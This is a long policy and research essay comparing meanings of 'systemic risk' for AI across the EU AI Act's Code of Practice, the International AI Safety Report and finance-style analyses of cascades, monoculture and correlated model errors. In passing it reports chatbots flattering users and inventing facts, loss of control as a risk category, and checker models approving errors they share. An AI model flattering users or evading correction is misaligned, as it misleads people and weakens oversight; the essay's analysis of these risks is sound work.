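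They also put large-scale manipulation among the harms that many kinds of model can cause. If they are right, the drafters did not apply the frontier principle strictly, because the final list still requires providers to assess manipulation. The best defence of the list is probably that models become more persuasive as they become more capable, whereas bias does not obviously get worse. That would be a reason to treat the two harms differently, but evidence about how each changes with capability could overturn it.

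Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason for leaving a risk off the list. Carey notes that threats to democracy and fundamental rights are more abstract and harder to quantify than threats to life and safety. But harmful manipulation is on the list, even though Vanschoren says its evaluation is at an early stage. There are also many tests for bias. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations whose subjects include bias against social groups, though he warns that many of them are narrow and that some use model-written questions, which can be unreliable.

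A more practical argument for the short list is that other laws deal with discrimination. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover hiring and credit scoring, where much of the damage would occur, but they do not apply until December 2027. General anti-discrimination law already applies, but it does not require developers to test a model before releasing it.

In January 2026 the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to address a harm to fundamental rights. It opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform through its Grok tool, as Help Net Security reports in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Non-consensual intimate images are among the Code's examples, and xAI, which develops Grok, has signed the chapter. But the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for models, so its choice of law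 is weak evidence of what it would do today.

### Ambiguities that providers could exploit

Karathanasis worries that providers will exploit the definition's vagueness. He objects to the pairing of "high-impact" capabilities with a "significant impact" on the market, because the phrases sound alike but the first concerns where the risk comes from and the second how far the harm extends. He checks the draft taxonomy against five factors: impact on the market, impact on society, both together, spread from one sector to others, and dependence on context.

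A summary of the paper by his research group describes two ways a provider could avoid having to assess a risk. The provider could admit that the risk is significant but deny that it is "systemic", or argue that it fits none of the categories in the taxonomy.

The final Code requires signatories to assess the four specified risks, including cyber offence, however they interpret the phrase "Union market". A signatory could still argue that a particular danger falls outside the wording of an entry, for instance that a wave of crude scams is not a "sophisticated" cyberattack. For all other risks, that kind of argument would rarely work, because the five types are so broad that almost any serious harm fits one of them. But a signatory can still easily argue that one of these other risks doesn't meet the definition in Article 3(65), because the Code refers signatories who are in doubt about Appendix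 1 back to that definition, where Karathanasis found the ambiguity.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act to demand documents, evaluate models and require corrective measures. An official told Soares that the AI Office wants to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

The Commission's description of systemic risks does not match the compulsory list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names five risks of large-scale harm that providers of the most advanced models must address: the four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights". Fortune (2026) quoted the same five.

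The Commission's statement introduces the five risks with "such as" and concerns duties under the Act, which are wider than the Code's list of four, so it does not show that the Commission has added a compulsory risk. A Commission press release from July 2025, when the Code came out, already gave fundamental rights as an example of what systemic risks can affect, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

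The statement may still have some effect. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must take into account relevant information that the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, communicates through public releases. A provider that left fundamental rights off its first list could therefore expect to have to explain why. The statement leaves unclear whether the provider must keep them on its final list.

The first requests for information followed in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

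According to Mondaq, there were two sets of inquiries. One dealt with safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 had linked the figure of thirty to questions about safety measures. If Mondaq is right, the safety inquiry may involve far fewer companies than Arab48 suggested.

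Sources also differ on how binding the requests are. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, as opposed to models, Mondaq says a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. For models, Article 91 allows the Commission to require documents, and an inadequate reply can lead to an evaluation by the AI Office. The title alone therefore does not show that companies could ignore the questions.

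Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. These could in principle cover how a company chose which risks to assess, but the topics Mondaq lists for the safety questions concern what providers do about risks they have already identified.

Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office met with signatories in July 2026 and explained that evidence of how people actually use a model can inform the assessment of systemic risk. The office also told signatories to rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Under such a clause, a company typically counts only the danger that its model adds to what other models already make possible.

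The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from late October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and provides a checklist. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers the qualifications and independence of outside testers. Both help a company that already has a list of risks, but they don't cover which risks the list should include.

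### Have the firms been left to define the term?

Carey argues that the AI Act delegates key decisions about what systemic risk covers to private actors. In his view, the term gives the appearance of regulatory action but leaves open which risks exist and how far they extend. Hacker and colleagues cite two related concerns. Palumbo asks how much political discretion the EU's rules on systemic risk grant, and to whom. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario argue that different disciplines can legitimately describe systemic risks in incompatible ways and that regulators have no principled way to reconcile them. The two providers' disagreement about lonely users would be a small example.

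Carey's charge is too strong for the four specified risks. Independent experts chose them after several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other experts, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board accepted the Code as adequate. One can object that unelected experts made a political choice when they left out discrimination, but this differs from Carey's objection because the regulated companies did not make that choice.

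The charge applies better to how signatories decide how much risk is too much, a point Carey presses less hard. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them, so two companies could find the same danger from biological weapons and reach different decisions about release. For risks outside the four specified risks, a signatory decides both whether the risk is systemic and whether it is acceptable.

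The obvious reply to Carey is that the AI Office can review all of this. Signatories must give it unredacted access to their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they manage systemic risk, within five business days of confirming them. They also send it reports on their models. The AI Office can publish guidance, which signatories have agreed to follow when interpreting the chapter. If it thinks a provider dropped a risk without good reason, it can ask for documents, run its own tests and request changes, so the provider's own risk assessment is not final.

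The value of a power of review depends on the staff who use it, though. In July 2025 the chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier. The Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had requested. A panel of 60 experts also supports the Commission. These steps should make bad assessments easier to notice.

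In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules, because providers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. They do not have to disclose these as decisions. More staff would not solve this problem. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. If the taxonomy also covered the risks that each provider considered and dropped, the AI Office could see where one company had kept a risk that another had left out, and ask both for their reasons.

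## The International AI Safety Report: harms from widespread deployment

The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks, but the International AI Safety Report classifies none of them as systemic. It puts weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The Report's writers almost certainly knew the EU's meaning, since Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Report, also helped write the Code's safety chapter.

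Governments commissioned the Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain because they wanted a shared account of the science. More than 100 experts contribute to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The Report recommends no policies and creates no legal duties, so its categories can be looser than a legislator's.

### Sorting risks by how the harm comes about

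The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. In malicious use, someone sets out to do harm, for example by cloning a voice to trick a victim into sending money. In a malfunction, the AI fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way, for example by giving false medical advice. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy.

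A systemic risk in this sense can arise even when nobody misuses a model and the model makes no mistakes. For example, if translation agencies everywhere use a model that translates contracts quickly and accurately, they may need fewer translators, and some translators would then lose their income. A better model might increase this harm.

The International AI Safety Report warns that a risk can belong to more than one category. Dependence on AI, for example, appears as an unintended harm in the section on manipulation, which comes under malicious use, and again among the systemic risks. The glossary also defines "passive loss of control", in which people rely on AI so widely for important decisions that human control weakens. This would result from widespread deployment, but the report puts loss of control as a whole under malfunctions.

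### The footnote and the glossaries

In a footnote to its introduction, the 2026 edition defines systemic risks as those that result from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy". It also notes there that the EU AI Act uses the term differently, for models that pose "risks of large-scale harm".

The footnote puts those last words in quotation marks, but they are not in the Act's definition in Article 3(65). They read like a plain-language summary of the law. The European Commission described systemic risks in much the same way when it began enforcing the rules for models in August 2026, but that was six months after the footnote appeared.

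The phrase leaves out the clearest difference between the two meanings, which is that the Act covers only risks from certain kinds of model. Mass unemployment would also be a large-scale harm, and a reader who has only the footnote could conclude that the Act covers any harm that is big enough.

The glossaries are more accurate. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), defines systemic risks in its glossary as "broader societal risks" that go beyond what individual models or systems can do, and notes that the AI Act defines the term differently. The 2026 glossary repeats this note. Both glossaries quote Article 3(65), but only as far as the words "having a significant impact", so they omit its references to the Union market and the value chain.

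The report's definition of systemic risk changed between editions. In the 2026 glossary, systemic risks arise from the way AI changes "human behaviour, organisational practices, or societal structures", not directly from its capabilities. This is nearly the opposite of the AI Act's definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The glossary definition also differs from the footnote in the same edition because it covers the development of AI as well as its deployment. If only a few rich countries can afford to build advanced models and the rest of the world comes to depend on them, the glossary would include that problem, but the footnote might not, because the problem starts before any model is widely deployed. The footnote would cover the electricity that data centres use to answer users' questions, since this results from wide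 deployment, but the glossary might not, because electricity use is not obviously a change in behaviour, organisations or social structures.

### Six systemic risks in 2025, two in 2026

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
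| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |

The list of malicious uses hardly changed in those thirteen months, while only one of the six systemic risks remained. Bengio and colleagues explain that after consultation they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They consider a rigorous review most valuable there because so much is uncertain. They give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics that the earlier edition covered and the new one does not. They also want to complement the work of bodies that consider broader concerns, such as the United Nations' Independent International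 Scientific Panel on AI.

The narrower scope directly explains why three of the five missing systemic risks were dropped. The same reasoning may apply to the other two, market concentration and the research divide, though neither is among the report's examples. The labour section still covers a related concern, inequality between countries, and cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. The narrower scope does not by itself explain why human autonomy was added to the list.

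The Report's new focus on the frontier brings it a little closer to the AI Act but fits the two remaining risks only loosely. People in aviation trusted automated systems too much long before chatbots, and a companion app probably does not need the newest model to make a lonely person dependent on it.

An interim edition came out in May 2024, before the two full editions. Bengio says the January 2025 edition was more scientifically rigorous, covered new topics such as open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and had a structure more useful to policymakers. He also reports developments since the interim edition in research on jobs, the research divide, market concentration, privacy and copyright. This suggests that the list of systemic risks changed much less in 2025 than it did a year later.

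### Single points of failure

One entry on the 2025 list is close to the financial meaning of systemic risk. Bengio describes a market in which a few companies dominate, partly because a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Three companies controlled 67 percent of cloud computing, on which most other developers depend. If banks, hospitals and other critical organisations rely on the same few AI systems, one bug or security flaw could disrupt them all at once. These organisations would have a common exposure, like the two banks that had both lent to the same property developers.

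The failure of a widely used product does not fit the idea of harm without an attacker or a fault, because a bug is a malfunction and an attack through a security flaw is malicious use. It is systemic because so many organisations depend on the same product, whatever sets off the failure. Bengio adds that researchers had no established way to model such events, since it is hard to predict how a failure would spread through complex societal systems.

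The 2026 edition no longer has a separate section on this risk. Bengio and colleagues mention it only briefly, in the chapter on risk management, where they note that wider adoption across sectors has increased the potential points of failure. The pages on systemic risks therefore leave out the version of the idea that a bank supervisor would recognise most easily.

### Evidence on jobs

Bengio and colleagues cite a study estimating that around 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI. A job is exposed if AI can perform or assist with some of its tasks, but an exposed job will not necessarily disappear.

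Whether workers lose out depends largely on demand. Suppose ten translators each produce 100 pages a week, and AI raises that to 125. Eight translators can now produce the same 1,000 pages, so two jobs are at risk if demand stays the same. If translation becomes cheaper and customers order 1,250 pages, all ten translators keep their jobs. A 25 percent gain is realistic, since most experiments in real workplaces found gains of 15 to 30 percent.

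AI's effect on wages and employment also depends on which tasks it takes over. Research in the 2026 edition indicates that when AI automates the expert parts of a job, more people can do it, so employment grows but wages fall. When AI automates the simple parts, the job requires more skill, so wages rise but fewer people work in it.

So far, total employment shows no clear effect. Two national studies, one from Denmark and one from the United States, found no relationship between overall employment and AI exposure or adoption. Studies of particular groups found more:

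- **Freelance writers.** Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent.
- **Other freelancers.** Demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as translation, dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent.
- **Young workers.** In exposed American jobs, employment of younger workers declined, while that of older workers held steady or rose.
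- **New recruits.** British firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

These findings are consistent with the national studies, because a loss among beginners in a few occupations barely changes a national total, and growth elsewhere can hide it. But most of the research uses exposure to AI as a stand-in for use, because there is little data on who uses AI at work. A decline among young programmers, for instance, could partly reflect a slump in the technology industry at the same time.

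The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025. The share of American workers who used general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by mid-2025. The lack of an effect on total employment is therefore weak evidence about how more capable and more widely used systems would affect it.

Economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs and wages. Some expect modest effects, or enough new jobs to make up for the lost ones. Others argue that wages and employment could fall a great deal if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. Much of the dispute is about whether AI will ever do nearly everything more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work for people will appear.

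### Evidence on human autonomy

Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as people's ability to form their own beliefs, values and goals and to act on them. One worry is that people lose skills when they leave work to AI. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower three months after they began working with it. Another study, of 666 people, found that heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. This second result is weaker evidence of skill loss, because people who think less critically may use AI more.

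People also tend to trust automated systems too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. In a separate study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own beliefs.

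AI companions are chatbots that offer friendship or romance, and some have tens of millions of users. Several studies associate heavy use with loneliness and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or make no measurable difference.

Small percentages can matter when a product has many users. According to OpenAI's data, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or slightly more than a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment. About 0.07 percent, or 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. ChatGPT may not have caused any of these crises, because a considerable number of people in a group this large would be in crisis anyway, and vulnerable people seem to use chatbots more.

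Nearly all of this evidence is about individuals. An effect on society as a whole would be, for example, officials relying on AI for so long that they could no longer oversee it. Some researchers think damage to individuals could build up across economic, political and social systems until it passes a threshold and harms society more broadly. Bengio and colleagues call such possibilities highly speculative and note that nobody has a good way to measure them. There is reasonable evidence that AI can weaken some people's skills and judgement. Whether this is a systemic risk depends on whether harm to many separate people is enough to count as one.

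### Harms that no test of a model can find

The Report's meaning of the term is useful mainly because some harms depend on conditions outside the model. In the translation example, the model and the productivity gain are the same whether customers want 1,000 pages or 1,250, but two jobs are at risk at 1,000 pages and none at 1,250. The developer cannot learn whether jobs will be lost by testing the model, because that depends on the agencies and their customers. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, may not reliably predict effects on employment or wages, even when they consist of real work tasks.

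This claim goes further than saying that today's tests are poor. The 2026 edition also describes language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A better test could detect that problem because it is in the models' behavior, but no improvement in testing would reveal how many pages the agencies' customers will order.

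The remedies are different too. The International AI Safety Report discusses several, including slower deployment to give workers time to adapt and better data on how adoption affects jobs and pay. It also mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too much on AI. Governments and employers would have to do most of this, though the company that developed the model can help, for instance by sharing data on how people use it.

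### What holds the category together?

The systemic category sometimes seems to hold whatever doesn't fit under malicious use or malfunctions. The clearest example is privacy, which is on the 2025 list. A model that reveals a sensitive detail about someone from its training data harms that person even if hardly anyone uses the model. Bengio also includes criminals who use AI to infer people's secrets, which is malicious use in the ordinary sense. The 2026 list is more coherent, because large effects on employment do require wide deployment. But its section on autonomy still covers faults in chatbots' behaviour, such as inventing facts or flattering users.

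Wide deployment also worsens the other two kinds of harm, so it does not set this category apart very well either. A voice-cloning tool does more damage when millions of people use it, and so does a medical chatbot that gives bad advice.

The definition also lacks a mechanism. The central bankers of 1990 had a definition that let them follow a loss from one bank to the next and calculate where it would stop. "Widespread deployment" only describes the circumstances in which harm occurs, so each harm needs its own explanation. The explanation for jobs involves demand and the division of tasks, while the one for automation bias involves people's reluctance to make an effort. The lack of a mechanism matters little in a chapter heading, but in a law it would leave a company unable to tell what to measure or when a risk was small enough to accept.

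A more practical difficulty is that the list changes between editions. Environmental damage is a standard example of systemic risk in the first edition and is absent from the second. This could reasonably be described as a change in the Report's scope and not in the term's meaning, but anyone who uses "systemic risk" in the Report's sense still has to say which edition they mean.

A week after the first full edition came out, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticised it from the standpoint of system safety, an engineering discipline that studies how accidents happen in complex systems. Dobbe argues that safety is a property of the whole system of software, people, organisations and rules in which a model operates, so a model cannot be safe or unsafe in isolation.

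He supports this with two examples. A perfectly reliable facial recognition system can do serious harm if its owner uses it to target a minority. A weather forecast for pilots can be wrong without putting anyone in danger, because pilots receive new measurements during the flight and have trained for sudden changes. Making a model more reliable is therefore neither enough to make its use safe nor always necessary.

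Dobbe also objects that the 2025 glossary defines a system as one or more models with other components, such as a user interface, and leaves out the people who use the product. As a result, the Report uses "system" to mean a piece of software, even though its "systemic risks" concern society.

If Dobbe is right, calling only one of the three categories systemic may mislead readers into thinking that malicious use and malfunctions are problems of the model alone, when they also depend on people and institutions. False medical advice, for example, harms a patient only if nobody catches the error in time. Dobbe does not take the argument this far. He criticizes the Report as a whole for concentrating on technical fixes.

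He also complains that the 2025 edition lists risks in all three categories without discussing how complete the lists are or how the authors chose them. Bengio and colleagues have since addressed part of this complaint by stating that their chapter on risks is not an exhaustive survey and giving a reason for concentrating on the frontier.

Dobbe's argument is strong against the claim that tests of a model can prove it safe. It is a weaker reason to give up the three categories, because they separate harms that need different responses. For example, a bank can check callers' identities more carefully to stop fraud with cloned voices, but that would not help a young translator who cannot find a first job.

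## The finance-inspired meaning: failures that spread or strike together

The International AI Safety Report removed its section on single points of failure in 2026. Researchers who stay close to the financial meaning of systemic risk focus mainly on such failures and on those that spread from one part of a system to the next. They care much less about how advanced a model is than about what depends on it.

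### How AI failures spread or coincide

Suppose one company's model summarises firms' accounts, a bank's model turns the summaries into credit scores, and a fund's model uses the scores to trade the firms' bonds. If a summary misstates a debt, the error reaches the fund, even though the fund has never dealt with the company that produced the summary. This is a cascade, and checks along the way can limit it, much as a bank's capital limits the spread of losses. For example, a loan officer can stop the error by comparing the score with the original accounts, but only if the bank still employs someone to do this.

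Cascades can also spread between sectors. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) advised the European Systemic Risk Board that a failure in an AI system running an energy grid or telecom network could cause a financial crisis by paralysing digital payments and trading.

Organisations that depend on the same thing can fail together without one failure causing another. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a hub with spokes that have no dealings with each other but all suffer if the hub fails. They treat critical services with very few suppliers as a separate source of risk. Their example is the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024 (they give the year as 2025). That update did not involve AI, but a faulty update to a widely used model could have the same effect. A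 dataset can also be a hub. If several lenders train their own models on the same credit records, and those records include few recent immigrants, all the lenders may misjudge the same applicants.

Feedback arises when systems react to each other, as trading programs do. Suppose bad news pushes a share price down by 2 percent of its starting value, and trading agents respond to each fall by selling enough to cause another 0.9 times as large. The next two falls are 1.8 and 1.62 percent, and the total approaches 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 percent. If a third of the agents instead buy with the same force after each fall, the multiplier drops from 0.9 to 0.3 and the total fall shrinks to about 2.9 percent. The price can collapse without any agent malfunctioning, and each may be following a rule that would be sensible if the others followed different ones.

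So far, "flash crashes" of this kind have done limited damage. Cecchetti and colleagues note that prices quickly recovered and few institutions suffered. They worry that AI could make other parts of the financial system react as fast as high-frequency traders do now.

One event can combine these mechanisms. If a bank discovers a flaw in a model that many others also use, the others may rush to abandon their positions before they know whether the flaw affects them, much like depositors in a bank panic. People tend to trust algorithms heavily and then drop them quickly after an error, which would make such a rush more likely.

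### Ten hospitals

If ten hospitals each use an AI tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency and fails on 1 percent of days, the expected number of hospitals with a failure is 0.1 a day, whether they use ten independent tools or share one. But the chance that all ten have a failure on the same day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, with independent tools and 1 percent, or three to four days a year, with a shared tool.

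The two arrangements are equally dangerous if we compare only the expected number of failures. The shared tool even looks safer if we count the days on which any hospital has a failure, because with independent tools that happens on 9.6 percent of days.

The shared tool is worse because hospitals can normally help each other. Suppose the region can cope when tools fail at up to three hospitals, since the others can take their patients. If the tools are independent, four or more fail together on about two days in a million, or about once in 1,400 years. The shared tool overwhelms the region every time it fails.

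The example also shows how a systemic risk in this sense differs from a large harm. A fire in one hospital might kill more people than a failure of the shared tool, but it would not be systemic unless it overwhelmed the other hospitals too.

Complete independence is rare. If the ten tools come from ten companies but run on one cloud service, and that service fails on 0.1 percent of days, all ten hospitals lose their tools on the same day about once every three years. A buyer who compared only the companies' names would miss this shared dependence.

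### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. The usual worry is therefore that a shared algorithm will work well until a shock changes conditions, and then fail everyone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

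In this model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Nobody can see the candidates' true value, so each firm ranks them using either its own reviewers or an algorithm that both can get from the same vendor. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Reviewers at different firms make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than the reviewers, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, including the same mistakes.

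A small example shows the problem. It uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the reviewers and 2.2 for the algorithm, and let three candidates be worth 100, 50 and 0. The reviewers then put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm 60 percent. On average, a firm's new employee is worth:

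| | If the other firm uses its own reviewers | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| With its own reviewers | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| With the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 61.9, slightly less than the 62.1 it would have had if both had kept their reviewers.

The loss comes from the second hire. If the first firm overlooks the best candidate, a second firm with its own reviewers may still find her, but one using the same ranking repeats the mistake. In the example, both firms pass over the best candidate 11.6 percent of the time with their own reviewers and 12.4 percent with the more accurate algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic planning, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

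Their theorem depends on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who should come first, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also be better off when the firm before it uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though this leaves them jointly worse off.

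The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the reviewers. If a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm prefers its own reviewers, because an independent ranking is worth more than a copy. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually does equally well with either. By the second condition, reviewers are worth less to a firm when its rival uses the algorithm than when its rival also uses reviewers. So at this point, two firms using the algorithm do worse than two firms using reviewers. If the algorithm improves a little more, both firms strictly prefer it, but both would still be better off if neither had it.

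If the algorithm is much better than the reviewers, sharing it is better for everyone. When sharing does cause a loss, the loss can be small. It is about 4 percent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets .551 instead of .552. But they can also construct cases in which sharing turns the total value of the hires from positive to negative, because an employee may be worth less than his wages. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard way to describe imperfect rankings, sharing makes no difference. In one simulation with fifteen candidates, a firm did better by copying its competitor's ranking than by making an equally accurate one of its own.

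Later work has mostly found the danger to be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an exact limit on how much a hiring market can lose this way and concludes that there seems to be no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that losses stay modest if firms can choose rationally whether to adopt the common technology. It also points out that a shared algorithm can combine the judgements of many different ones. In its comparisons, a shared algorithm that averaged many estimates produced the best hires, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did noticeably worse.

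An average of this kind addresses Kleinberg and Raghavan's worry about accuracy, but it doesn't protect the hospitals from a shared outage. If ten companies' tools feed one combined service and that service goes down, all ten hospitals lose it at once. The hiring results are also weak evidence of systemic risk in the financial sense, since the labour market still works, only slightly less well.

### The same people rejected everywhere

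A small average loss can include large losses for particular people. If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can apply to another, but this does not help if the other employer uses the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, proposes measuring this by comparing the share of people who fail with every decision-maker to the share expected if the decisions were independent. Hacker and colleagues cite the paper in their discussion of widely used models.

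If three employers each reject half of all applicants, independent decisions would leave 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent of people with three rejections. If the actual share is 30 percent, the ratio of actual to expected is 2.4. A ratio above 1 does not prove that a shared algorithm is the cause, because every haulage company would reject an applicant without a driving licence, whether or not the companies share an algorithm. Comparing the ratio for the same task with and without a shared component is more informative.

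Bommasani and colleagues made such comparisons on standard datasets from research on algorithmic fairness. Models trained on the same data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss much of it. Results were mixed for different tools built on the same underlying model, and depended on how developers had adapted it. The mixed results matter for the AI Act's picture of a fault passing from a model to the products built on it. Products that share a model can fail together, but the extent to which they do has to be measured.

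### Do different models make different mistakes?

A hospital or bank might try to avoid common exposure by buying models from different companies. This helps little if the models are wrong about the same things.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three competing companies, on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but without the suspect questions the average correlation was still 0.78.

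Correlated errors limit how much a user gains by averaging the three models' forecasts. If three forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with correlation r between each pair, the variance of their average error is (1 + 2r)/3 times that of a single forecaster's error. At r = 0.77, averaging reduces the typical error by only about 8 percent, compared with about 32 percent at r = 0.2.

The second figure is roughly typical of human forecasters, for whom *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3. But that range comes from earlier research, and the questions may not be comparable. When something nobody expected happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Part of the high correlation may therefore reflect surprising events rather than similar models.

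*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a measure that avoids part of this problem. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for models that were individually more accurate.

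The link with accuracy is the more worrying result, because it suggests that models become more alike in their mistakes as they improve. A less worrying explanation for some of this is that one wrong answer is often closer to the truth than the others, and good models may both choose it for that reason. Either way, a user gains little by asking a second model for another opinion. Developers often use one language model to check the work of another, and a checker that shares the first model's mistakes will approve them.

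### What the financial authorities say

Financial authorities have more experience than anyone with common exposures and chains of failure, and since 2025 several have examined what AI adds to these risks. They broadly agree that the dangers are real but mostly in the future, and that nobody has good data on them.

The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, reported to the G20 that monitoring of AI was still at an early stage. Its report includes a case study of the AI supply chain, which examines how critical the main suppliers are to financial institutions, how concentrated they are, and how easily a bank could replace one. The report describes some weaknesses as "particularly difficult to monitor", including dependence on outside suppliers and correlations in markets (quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators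 Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025). These correspond to two of the mechanisms above, common exposure and feedback. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025) lists the obstacles to monitoring, including gaps in the data, no agreed definition of AI, and the difficulty of judging which AI services are critical.

Cecchetti and colleagues examined which of eleven existing features of AI could worsen five known sources of systemic risk in finance: common exposures, interconnected institutions, services without substitutes, debt, and assets that owners cannot sell quickly. The difficulty of monitoring AI could worsen all five, and concentration among AI suppliers and uniformity of models could each worsen four. The paper does not estimate the size of these effects, so a feature that worsens one source could be more dangerous than a feature that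 worsens four.

They also identify a gap in the usual stress tests. To test whether bank failures will spread, a supervisor starts with a matrix of what each bank owes the others. That matrix may show no link between two banks that use the same AI model to judge borrowers, although a flaw in the model would harm both. This is partly an old problem, since risk managers learned from the same textbooks long before AI, and four companies already supply more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems.

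The Bank of England has published the most on this kind of risk. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) set out four ways in which AI could threaten financial stability: decisions within banks and insurers, trading in markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* found little evidence that firms used advanced AI in ways that would present systemic risk. Few seemed to use it for core decisions on lending, insurance or trading.

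The committee's explanation was that firms considered the systems too unpredictable and too hard to interpret, and thought the risks of important uses exceeded the gains. The main protection at that point was therefore the firms' own caution. The committee expected this caution to weaken as the technology improved, and warned that adoption could then accelerate significantly. It also doubted that private incentives would make firms careful enough, because a firm that deploys AI agents might not bear the cost of a more volatile market. Schwarcz made the same argument in 2008 about risk-taking by financial firms.

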